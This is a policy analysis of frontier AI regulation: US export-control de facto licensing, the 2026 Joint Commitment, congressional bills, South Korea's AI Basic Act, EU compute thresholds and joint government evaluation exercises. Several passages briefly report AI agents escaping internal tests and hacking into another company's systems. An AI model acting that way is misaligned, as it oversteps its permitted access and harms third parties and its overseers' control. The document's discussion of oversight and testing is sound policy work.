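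Reynolds has a good case against a British veto that no other country shares, but a weak one against most of the committee's list. Protecting whistleblowers or requiring a report when an agent escapes doesn't delay a release. Parliament could also separate the tester from the regulator, so that AISI remained a scientific partner while another body enforced a narrow set of duties. Officials worry that even a separate regulator would damage AISI's access. They may be right, but an institute that loses access as soon as anyone can act on its findings offers little protection.

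### The American framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and then design a framework around it. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model met the standard for special treatment. The government could get access to such a model up to 30 days before release.

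Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory system of licences or permits for releasing a model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section creates a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a compulsory system would need. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't use it to plan ahead as they could with a published test. A detailed test of hacking ability might teach people how to hack, which is a good reason to keep the tasks secret, but the government could still publish the level of ability that concerns it.

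The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Lawfare). If it does prevent such sharing, the White House could end much of AISI's early testing without consulting the British government.

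### How a voluntary system became hard to refuse

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Export controls are laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Fable. An online service can't easily check each user's nationality, so a rule about foreigners can end access for Americans too. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July.

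Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

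OpenAI added that it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). RANE, a risk-analysis company, warns that such restrictions could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals sell models abroad. A twelve-day delay is unlikely to do that by itself. Unpredictable delays are a bigger problem, because a company has to promise customers a date without knowing whether the next delay will last twelve days or six months.

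### Does this amount to licensing?

The order does not require companies to get official approval before releasing a model, as an ordinary licensing system would. Adam Conner argues in the Lawfare article that the government has nevertheless created the equivalent of such a system. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the argument at greater length. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI technically agreed to a request, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market.

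Conner works for a progressive think tank that opposes much of what Trump does, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the "voluntary" programme would become compulsory approval, and thought the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved the prediction right.

These are only two cases, and they differ. Anthropic faced a legal order, while OpenAI received a request, and nobody outside knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI's managers may also have partly shared the security concerns, although Altman didn't sound very enthusiastic in his tweet. But a threat can work without being explicit, and after 12 June no developer could assume that declining was safe. "Licensing" is a fair description of what these companies experienced, although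 it doesn't accurately describe the law.

In some ways this arrangement is worse for a developer than a licence. An applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria, find out why an official refused and appeal to a court. A compulsory licensing system would also need authority from Congress. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions that lack clear rules and create major uncertainty for the industry.

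Conner says a president could abuse this power, for example by secretly treating the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner that gets a new model before an election, while excluding the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure and court review, possibly with the power to override the restrictions itself.

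The episode resembles the 2017 executive order that required federal agencies to use a voluntary cybersecurity framework. In both cases, officials attached a voluntary scheme to a power they already had. But export controls are a much blunter tool. They work well for stopping a model but are poorly suited to routine regulation, such as telling a developer to repeat a weak test or report an incident sooner.

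### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House tried a softer method at the end of September. After a meeting with Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The four points deal with the companies' internal controls and with outside evaluation, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*:

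- The companies will adopt controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models.
- They will give oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking into other systems.
- Third parties will evaluate them against broad assessment requirements.
- An independent committee of each company's board will review internal reports on how the controls are progressing.

The new promises address the summer's incidents more directly than the White House commitments of 2023 did. The 2023 commitments covered testing models for dangers and protecting their weights, while the new ones also cover what a model does inside the company. It is also easy to check whether a company has a board committee. But a committee isn't much of a safeguard by itself, since OpenAI had already agreed with California to have a safety committee when it lost control of its agents.

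The White House announced no way to enforce the promises. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, the agency with power over companies that mislead consumers. State consumer protection law could still apply to a signatory that lied about having a board committee, but it would be much less useful against one that interpreted the "broad" assessment requirements as it liked.

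In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the document as a step towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the commitment "a start". The companies have now made such a start with the White House twice in just over three years, so the important question is whether Congress or anyone else takes it further.

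### Three proposals in Congress

Trump opposes federal legislation on frontier AI, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that technical progress had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete. Members of Congress are still writing bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three major ones as of 4 December, none of which has become law. Representative Lori Trahan sponsors the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff sponsors the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

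All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. They would set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table adds a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the draft in October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), in The Next Web, describes it.

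| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | The government, if a model is dangerous | Stronger ones remain |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | The government, which must approve each advanced model first | Stronger ones remain |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government, if a model is dangerous | Stronger ones remain |
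| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

Only the MONITOR Act would openly create a licensing system. Under licensing, a company has to wait for approval, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays the release. If the company can release a model unless the government blocks it, the same slowness lets the model out. People who worry more about delay than about a release that can't be undone will prefer giving the government a power to block. But for open weights, which nobody can recall after people have downloaded them, requiring approval beforehand makes much more sense than a power to block that may be used too late.

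The FRONTIER Act's weakness is that it sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could have the power to stop a dangerous model without a rule defining beforehand what counts as dangerous. This would still improve on the export-control episode, because Congress would have granted the power openly, but companies would have to guess the standard, as they do now.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest into a developer's daily work. Evaluators inside the company could watch internal tests, during which agents have escaped, without waiting for the company to submit a finished model. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would have greatly simplified Hugging Face's position. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, a long time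 in an industry that releases new models every few weeks. Evaluators who work among a company's staff for years may also start to adopt the company's views, as bank examiners sometimes have.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a large developer would still need Illinois's annual audit. Companies often object to answering to several authorities about the same model. The objection has some merit, but replacing state laws with a weak federal one could leave developers with fewer duties than they have today.

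### What the companies have proposed

OpenAI asked Congress on 9 September for mandatory national rules that would apply to itself and its competitors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wanted common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, and clear rules on reporting incidents. Developers would have to pass an alignment evaluation before deployment, monitor their models for misalignment, and give prompt written notice when a model got around security controls.

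Several of these would have applied to OpenAI's conduct that summer. A duty to give notice when a model gets around controls would have covered the Hugging Face incident, which California's law didn't require the company to report. The hardest question is who would set the pass mark for the alignment evaluation. If each developer chose its own, the requirement would add little to companies' existing frameworks. A common pass mark would constrain developers, but it would probably favour OpenAI over smaller competitors, which can't afford a large testing team. Congress shouldn't reject the proposal for that reason, but it also shouldn't treat the proposal as a sacrifice by OpenAI.

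OpenAI also backed four California bills, whose subjects included independent evaluation and auditor standards. Governor Newsom signed two of them the day before OpenAI appealed to Congress.

Anthropic's leaked draft would give the government a narrower power to stop a model than any of the three congressional proposals. It would give developers the judicial review that Conner wants, which is an improvement on a secret decision in the White House. But its requirement that a catastrophe be "imminent" is demanding. If the biology model could help a novice make a weapon over six months, the government might struggle to prove that catastrophe was imminent on the day of release, even with strong evidence that the model was dangerous. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected to its effect on state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite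 that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

An industry standards body is also under discussion. It could write common tests faster than Congress, and its members know far more than most officials about how frontier models work. A well-known precedent in American finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. FINRA's rules have force because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. An AI body that companies could leave whenever they disliked a test would have neither advantage, and developers have already rewritten promises in their own frameworks when those promises became hard to keep.

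## Decrees and guidance that tell developers how to comply

South Korea put its safety duty for frontier models into a single article of a statute. The article requires developers to assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't define which models are powerful enough for the duty to apply. The government set that threshold in a decree and explained much of the rest in guidelines. Companies are legally bound by decrees but can usually ignore guidelines without breaking the law.

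A court can strike down a decree that exceeds the powers the statute gives ministers. Guidance creates no duties of its own, but most companies follow it because the officials who wrote it also decide whom to investigate, and because rewriting a compliance document is much cheaper than winning a court case.

### How far guidance protects a developer

An interpretation explains how an authority understands the law. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines of this kind on which companies and models fall under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the act. But the court held in 2005, in a case about a pipe makers' cartel, that when the Commission publishes rules for its own conduct, it can't depart from them in individual cases without good reason. A developer that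 follows the guidelines therefore has a good defence against the Commission, but a much weaker one against a customer who sues.

Korea's Framework Act on Administration similarly requires authorities to protect people's reasonable trust in them, unless doing so would seriously harm the public interest or a third party. That exception could matter a good deal for a law about dangerous AI.

A template shows a company what to write down and in what order. Following it protects the company from complaints that it left something out, but not from complaints that what it wrote is false. Some templates are binding in practice. For example, the AI Act requires developers to summarise their training content using the AI Office's template.

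A safe harbour gives the most protection, because a company that meets its conditions counts as having complied. Korea has a narrow one for high-impact AI, its term for systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A maker of AI medical devices that meets the equivalent duties under the country's medical laws is treated as having met them under the AI act. Officials can't create a safe harbour by issuing a guideline, because only a statute or decree can change what the law requires. Europe's presumption of conformity is slightly weaker than a safe harbour, since the regulator can rebut it.

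Help desks are the quickest source of guidance but give the least protection. Their staff answer a company's questions about its own product, usually for free. The answers are only as reliable as the facts the company supplies, and the staff rarely have the power to decide anything.

### The Korean safety duty

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit. The act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, Article 32 requires the companies it covers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, set up a risk management system, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

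Most of this repeats what companies had promised in Seoul. The main addition is that companies must share the results with a public authority. The main promise it leaves out is to withhold a model if its risks are too high.

The decree decides which systems the duty applies to. A system must meet all three of its conditions, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains for ZDNet Korea:

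- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total to train it
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights

A developer can check the compute condition with arithmetic. The other two are matters of opinion, and the one about serious effects is rather circular. Suppose a company has used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk assessment is meant to find out whether the model can do this. But if the company sincerely believes the model is harmless, it can conclude that the duty doesn't apply and skip the assessment.

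The ministry has published guidelines that are meant to help with such questions. They cover advanced AI safety, high-impact AI, the duties of AI businesses, impact assessments and the labelling of AI-generated content, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a note for American exporters. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the lawyer Andrew Eichen describes the guidelines as interpretive and likely to change. A developer can use them to predict what the ministry will accept this year, but they are not a sound basis for a five-year plan.

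A guideline sometimes goes further than the act. The act requires companies to label AI-generated content and doesn't distinguish visible labels from invisible ones. Under the guideline, a company that uses an invisible label must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports complaints that this makes invisible labels nearly useless. A company could refuse to give the extra notice and argue that the ministry had added a duty that isn't in the act. It might win, but few companies would want to risk testing that argument.

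### Did the duty apply to any model?

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the act took effect, the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria for the safety duty. The government also described the duty as a world first, which is hard to accept because the EU and California already had such duties in force.

The belief that no model qualified probably doesn't rest on compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how companies train their models, had estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025, five times the threshold. Outside estimates can be wrong, but an error that large seems unlikely. If the government accepted the estimate, it must have thought that Grok 4 failed one of the other two conditions. It is hard to see how a leading frontier model could fail the one about advanced technology,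 which leaves the one about serious effects. If officials read that condition so narrowly that no frontier model meets it, the duty has no effect.

Campaigners had feared this when the government published the draft decree in November 2025. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) records that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would "hinder AI competitiveness". Two months later, the government's statement supported the campaigners' criticism on frontier models. A duty that applied to nobody seems unlikely to have held the industry back, though companies may have been thinking of their next models or the act's other duties.

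A duty that applies to no one at first can still be useful. Legislators may prefer to agree on a rule before a particular company has a reason to fight it, and developers get time to prepare. But the duty only works if companies can tell when it starts to apply to them, and under the decree that depends on two judgements that no company can make with confidence.

### The criticism of the compute trigger

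*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that compute does not reliably predict risk and that Korea should drop it as a criterion. It recommends that the country's AI Safety Institute instead test systems after release, mainly in sectors where mistakes do the most harm, and publish the results.

The criticism has become stronger since legislators set these thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to answer. That computing power isn't training compute, so a model can become more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

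ITIF's alternative of testing after release is reasonable for software that sorts job applications, where the institute can find a fault and the company can correct it. But it is a poor way to discover that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, especially if people have already downloaded the weights. Compute works tolerably well for deciding which models to examine more closely before release, but badly as the only criterion for bringing a model under the law.

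Korea's decree requires a system to meet all three conditions before the law applies. The conditions on technology and effects can therefore exclude models, but they cannot bring in a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, such as one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk, but the Korean minister has no equivalent power.

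Members of the National Assembly have noticed the gap. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Another would require companies to decide beforehand what an AI agent may do. Power to designate models would fix the decree's most obvious fault but make the law less predictable for developers just under the threshold, so the ministry would need to publish its criteria.

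A capability threshold would avoid much of this argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed outside evaluation whenever AI reaches certain levels of ability. 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, sees some common ground between that idea and the Korean law. But someone has to test a model to learn what it can do, so a law that applied only to capable models would still need a simple rule for deciding which models to test.

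### What the help desk can and cannot settle

The Korea Software Industry Association runs the ministry's help desk, which opened when the act took effect. By late September the desk had received 461 online questions, according to 조's report, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact AI. Eight months in, companies were still asking about the basics, even though detailed guidelines were available. The number of questions alone doesn't prove that the law is unclear, because people ask about any new law and the desk is free.

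A company must decide for itself whether its system is high-impact before offering it. Under the ministry's guideline, it checks whether the system is used in an area the law lists, such as recruitment, and then how serious the effects are. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo compares software that corrects spelling in applications with software that ranks the applicants (정 (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*). Lee warns that if staff simply copy the ranking, a human signature on the final decision may not help the company much. In January, however, Jie had described high-impact AI as "fully automated" systems and reported the government's view that no Korean service yet qualified. An employer that relied on those remarks could misclassify its system.

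The desk can discuss such a case, but for a decision the company has to apply to the minister, with a description of the product and its training data. Lee advises leaving time for the reply before a launch. A written decision that the system isn't high-impact protects the company better than the desk's advice, because the ministry will find it hard to punish the company for relying on it, provided the company described the system honestly.

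Some questions need a change in the law. The act applies to businesses that "provide" AI, so a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it provides only loans. Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee raised this example at a Seoul seminar in November. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Kang did not endorse this reading but wanted the rules to exclude it. Otherwise, an applicant whom the software rejected would have little chance of finding out that AI was involved. A law professor at Hanyang University quoted by 조 similarly argued that the criteria for "serious effect" belong in the act or a binding decree, where companies can rely on them, rather than in a ministerial notice.

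In August the ministry also announced national AI ethics principles, which are not binding, and promised case studies and checklists for particular industries (Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). Public purchasing may have more effect. Companies can choose whether to assess how their high-impact systems affect basic rights, but government agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed. This gives companies that sell to the state a much stronger reason to read the guideline than an appeal to their values would.

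### A year without fines

The ministry said it would generally not investigate or fine companies for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Enforcement in other cases could begin in January 2027 at the earliest, and officials have said they may extend the period.

During this period, the ministry has suspended the penalties but not the duties. Lee makes this point to companies that might ignore the act in 2026. A company that does so will have no records to show when investigations begin. Still, the exception is narrow. If an agent escaped from a Korean laboratory and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify, and the ministry would not be committed to investigating it. California's law has much the same gap.

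Even after the grace period, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a small fraction of the maximum in California or the EU. According to Cooley, an American law firm, a company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, disobeying a corrective order, or refusing an inspection. Failing to assess a frontier model's risks isn't on the list, so the ministry could fine a company for that only if it refused an order to do the assessment. A $20,000 fine is unlikely to change a frontier developer's plans, so enforcing the duty depends on the minister's orders, which can include suspending a service that threatens safety. A suspension could cost a large developer far more than the fine.

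### Developers without an office in Korea

Most frontier developers are foreign, and a ministry can't easily deliver an order to a company with nobody in the country. The act therefore requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, who submits the safety results for a large model and deals with the ministry about high-impact AI. A company without a Korean address needs a representative if it meets any one of these tests:

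- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year

ITIF objects that revenue and user numbers have little to do with risk, and would apply the rule only to companies with high-impact systems, wherever they are based. But part of the rule's purpose is to give the ministry someone to contact, which a representative does even without making a model safer, so it makes sense to start with the companies that have the most Korean customers. The objection is stronger for a small foreign laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers, which could be subject to the safety duty without having to appoint a representative. A company below the thresholds also needs one once the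 ministry has fined it for disobeying an order, but by then the ministry has already had to reach the company without a representative.

### Calculating training compute

Europe's threshold is ten times lower than Korea's, so a developer can owe safety duties in one place and not in the other. To see how, take a model with 200 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. The usual estimate for a standard language model is

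training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from the work that each parameter does on each token. Reading the token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. For this model, the calculation is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the law presumes that the model has systemic risk. It would still be above the threshold even if the estimate were a third too high. Reaching the 10²⁶ threshold that Korea and California use would take more than five times as much compute.

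Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the developer counts only those in the formula. If our model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, its training would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would fall below the European threshold too. The formula covers only one pass of ordinary training, but the Commission's guidelines also count later training and the computing power used to generate artificial training data, which can add a good deal to the total.

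### A company that fine-tunes the model

Suppose another company trains the finished model further on 10 billion tokens of biology papers and laboratory protocols. This adds 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, about one fifteen-hundredth of the original total. The AI Act doesn't specify how much a company must change a model before it becomes the developer of a new one. If any change were enough, thousands of small businesses would have the same duties as a frontier laboratory.

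Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. For this model, the threshold is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens of further training. That is 500 times what the biology company used, so the company doesn't take on those duties. Another company that trained the model on 6 trillion more tokens would exceed the threshold, and because the original model has systemic risk, it would have to meet the full set of safety duties.

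| | European Union | South Korea's safety duty | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | No developer's duties | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Fine-tuning on 6 trillion tokens | Systemic-risk duties | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The one-third rule is easy to apply, and for most businesses it gives the right answer. A firm that teaches a model its own product catalogue shouldn't have to write a report on biological weapons. But the rule measures how much compute a firm uses to modify a model, not how dangerous the modified model is. Training on a few billion well-chosen tokens could make the model much better at laboratory work, and removing its training to refuse dangerous requests can take far less. The biology company could do both and still use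 hundreds of times less compute than the threshold. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, so the Commission could argue that such a company is a developer anyway. The company would reply that it had relied on the Commission's published rule, the same defence an honest business would have, and it would have a strong case.

Counting the total instead means that a small addition can push a model over the threshold. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is now just over 10²⁶, although the second company did only about 2% of the training. California mostly avoids this problem because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. Korea's decree refers to the cumulative total, which suggests that the modified system would meet the compute condition, but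 the three conditions don't specify which company must report. An interpretation could answer that question in a paragraph, and without one a small company would have to pay a lawyer for an uncertain answer.

### Guidance in Japan and China

Japan, whose AI act has no penalties, relies on guidance even more than Korea does. 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), guidelines for AI businesses from the communications and economy ministries, include a section for companies with advanced systems that is based on the G7's Hiroshima principles. The guidelines pass these international commitments on to developers, but neither the commitments nor the guidelines are binding, so no one can force a company to follow them.

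China also started with industry promises, but gave officials more ways to use the measures that followed. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by the country's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These commitments resemble the Seoul ones, but focus less on thresholds at which a company would stop developing or deploying a model.

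The national committee for cybersecurity standards then gave more detail in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it expanded in September 2025. The nonbinding framework discusses the risks of AI helping with weapons and of people losing control over AI, and recommends ways to deal with them. A separate national standard for generative AI services took effect that November and is officially recommended rather than compulsory. But under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the public, and officials can use the standard to judge the application. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to persuade those officials to approve the service anyway.

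This gives a recommended standard nearly the force of a decree, without the grace period or small fines that weaken Korea's rules. But the standard mostly covers what a chatbot may tell the public, including political content, discrimination and personal data. The risks that dominated the Bletchley and Seoul texts, such as biological weapons and loss of control, are still addressed mainly in the voluntary framework.

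## How a legal duty becomes a specific test

Suppose a legislature orders developers to assess whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer's safety team can't yet run a test, because it doesn't know who counts as a novice, how much help is too much, or how thoroughly to test the model before concluding that it can't give that much help. An inspector who arrives a year later would have no standard to compare the team's work with.

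### What a test has to settle

Seven things need an answer before the team can carry out the order and the inspector can check it:

1. the risk, such as a person with a basic science degree using the model to make a known pathogen
2. the capability threshold, such as being able to guide that person through the laboratory steps where most people fail
3. the task set, meaning the questions or exercises that stand in for the real work
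4. the effort that testers make to draw out the model's full ability (specialists call this elicitation)
5. the evaluator's access, including how many weeks they get and whether they can use a version without refusal training
6. the pass mark, which here is the score at which the company concludes that the model has reached the threshold, so a high score is bad news
7. the consequence of reaching it

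The capability threshold describes what the model could do for a real person, while the pass mark is a score on a particular set of tasks. A company that sets its pass mark at 60% on a quiz about laboratory mistakes is claiming that a model with that score could help a real novice fix a failed experiment. The company needs evidence for this claim, ideally from a trial in which some novices work with the model and others work without it.

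The number of attempts a test allows can change the result as much as the choice of model does. If a model completes a task on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 65% for ten. If the threshold is 50%, the same model is below it with five attempts and above it with ten. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' practices, records some weapons-related results based on five attempts. No number is obviously correct, because a criminal can try as often as they like, but a novice may not be able to tell which of ten answers is right.

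### Following the Seoul promise

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it. Their commitments set the timing of the assessment but leave most other questions to each company. More usefully, 27 nations agreed at the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models' help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. None of the EU code, California's SB 53 and South Korea's act uses a shared threshold of this kind, so companies still write their own.

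Developers make their legal duties more specific in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives someone with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This defines the risk and the threshold fairly well, but the tasks and scores mostly appear in the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, and the company can change them from one release to the next. Smaller developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template based mainly on the EU code, but they must fill in its placeholders with their own answers.

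The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives numbers for some parts of testing. Testers should have enough time, and the code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It suggests qualifications for testers, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Where appropriate, it also calls for giving testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

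The company must send the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a software fault had spoiled a fifth of the tasks, five random examples would include none of the spoiled tasks about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The Office can ask for a larger sample, and it should do so routinely.

Under SB 53, a company has to follow its own framework. If the company commits in that framework to ten attempts at each of 200 laboratory tasks, it has to make all 2,000.

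Developers covered by South Korea's Article 32 must send their results to the minister, and a draft notice gave them three months after confirmation to do so, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under that deadline, a company could assess its model before release, as it promised in Seoul, but the government might not see the results until the model was already on sale.

The table shows what each text fixes. "Developer" means that the company decides, usually in its framework.

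| | Seoul commitments | EU code | California's SB 53 | South Korea's Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Developer | Four named risks, plus others the developer finds | Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it | Developer |
| Capability threshold | Developer | Developer, in measurable tiers and with reasons | Developer | Developer |
| Task set | Developer | Developer, using state-of-the-art methods | Developer | Developer |
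| Effort | Developer | Must match what a realistic attacker could do | Developer | Developer |
| Evaluator's access | Developer | Adequate access and time, usually 20 working days | Developer describes its use of outsiders | Developer |
| Pass mark | Developer | Developer, with a safety margin | Developer | Developer |
| Consequence | No release if mitigation fails | No release until the risk is acceptable | Whatever the framework promises | Developer must reduce the risk |

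Under all of these texts, only the developer chooses the tasks and the pass mark. A common method would make developers' results easier to compare, and government institutes have been trying to write one since 2024.

### What happened when governments ran the same test

In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They used a model that anyone can download and well-known public benchmarks because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama.

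Teams from Singapore, Britain and America tested the same model on a set of school maths problems, and their first scores were 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4% respectively. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they compared code and transcripts, they found differences in their limits on answer length and in how their software extracted the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If a law had set a pass mark of 92%, Singapore would initially have failed a model that the other two passed, only because of how it had set up its software.

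The next test asked the model questions about short passages, including some that the passage didn't answer. The score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. The American testers had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic.

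This gap is more serious for a legislature. Debugging removed most of the difference in the maths scores, but here the teams hadn't made any mistakes. They had put in different amounts of effort, and all of them could defend what they did. Unless a rule specifies how much effort is required, a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous task can get one without cheating by not trying very hard.

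A second exercise, in early 2025, looked at testing in different languages, and a third, published that July, dealt with agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how members used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether two models would leak sensitive information or take part in fraud. Two other models marked the results, and people checked the marking. The marking models disagreed with the people about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. Developers rely on such marking because people can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, but a regulator shouldn't accept it unless people have checked a sample.

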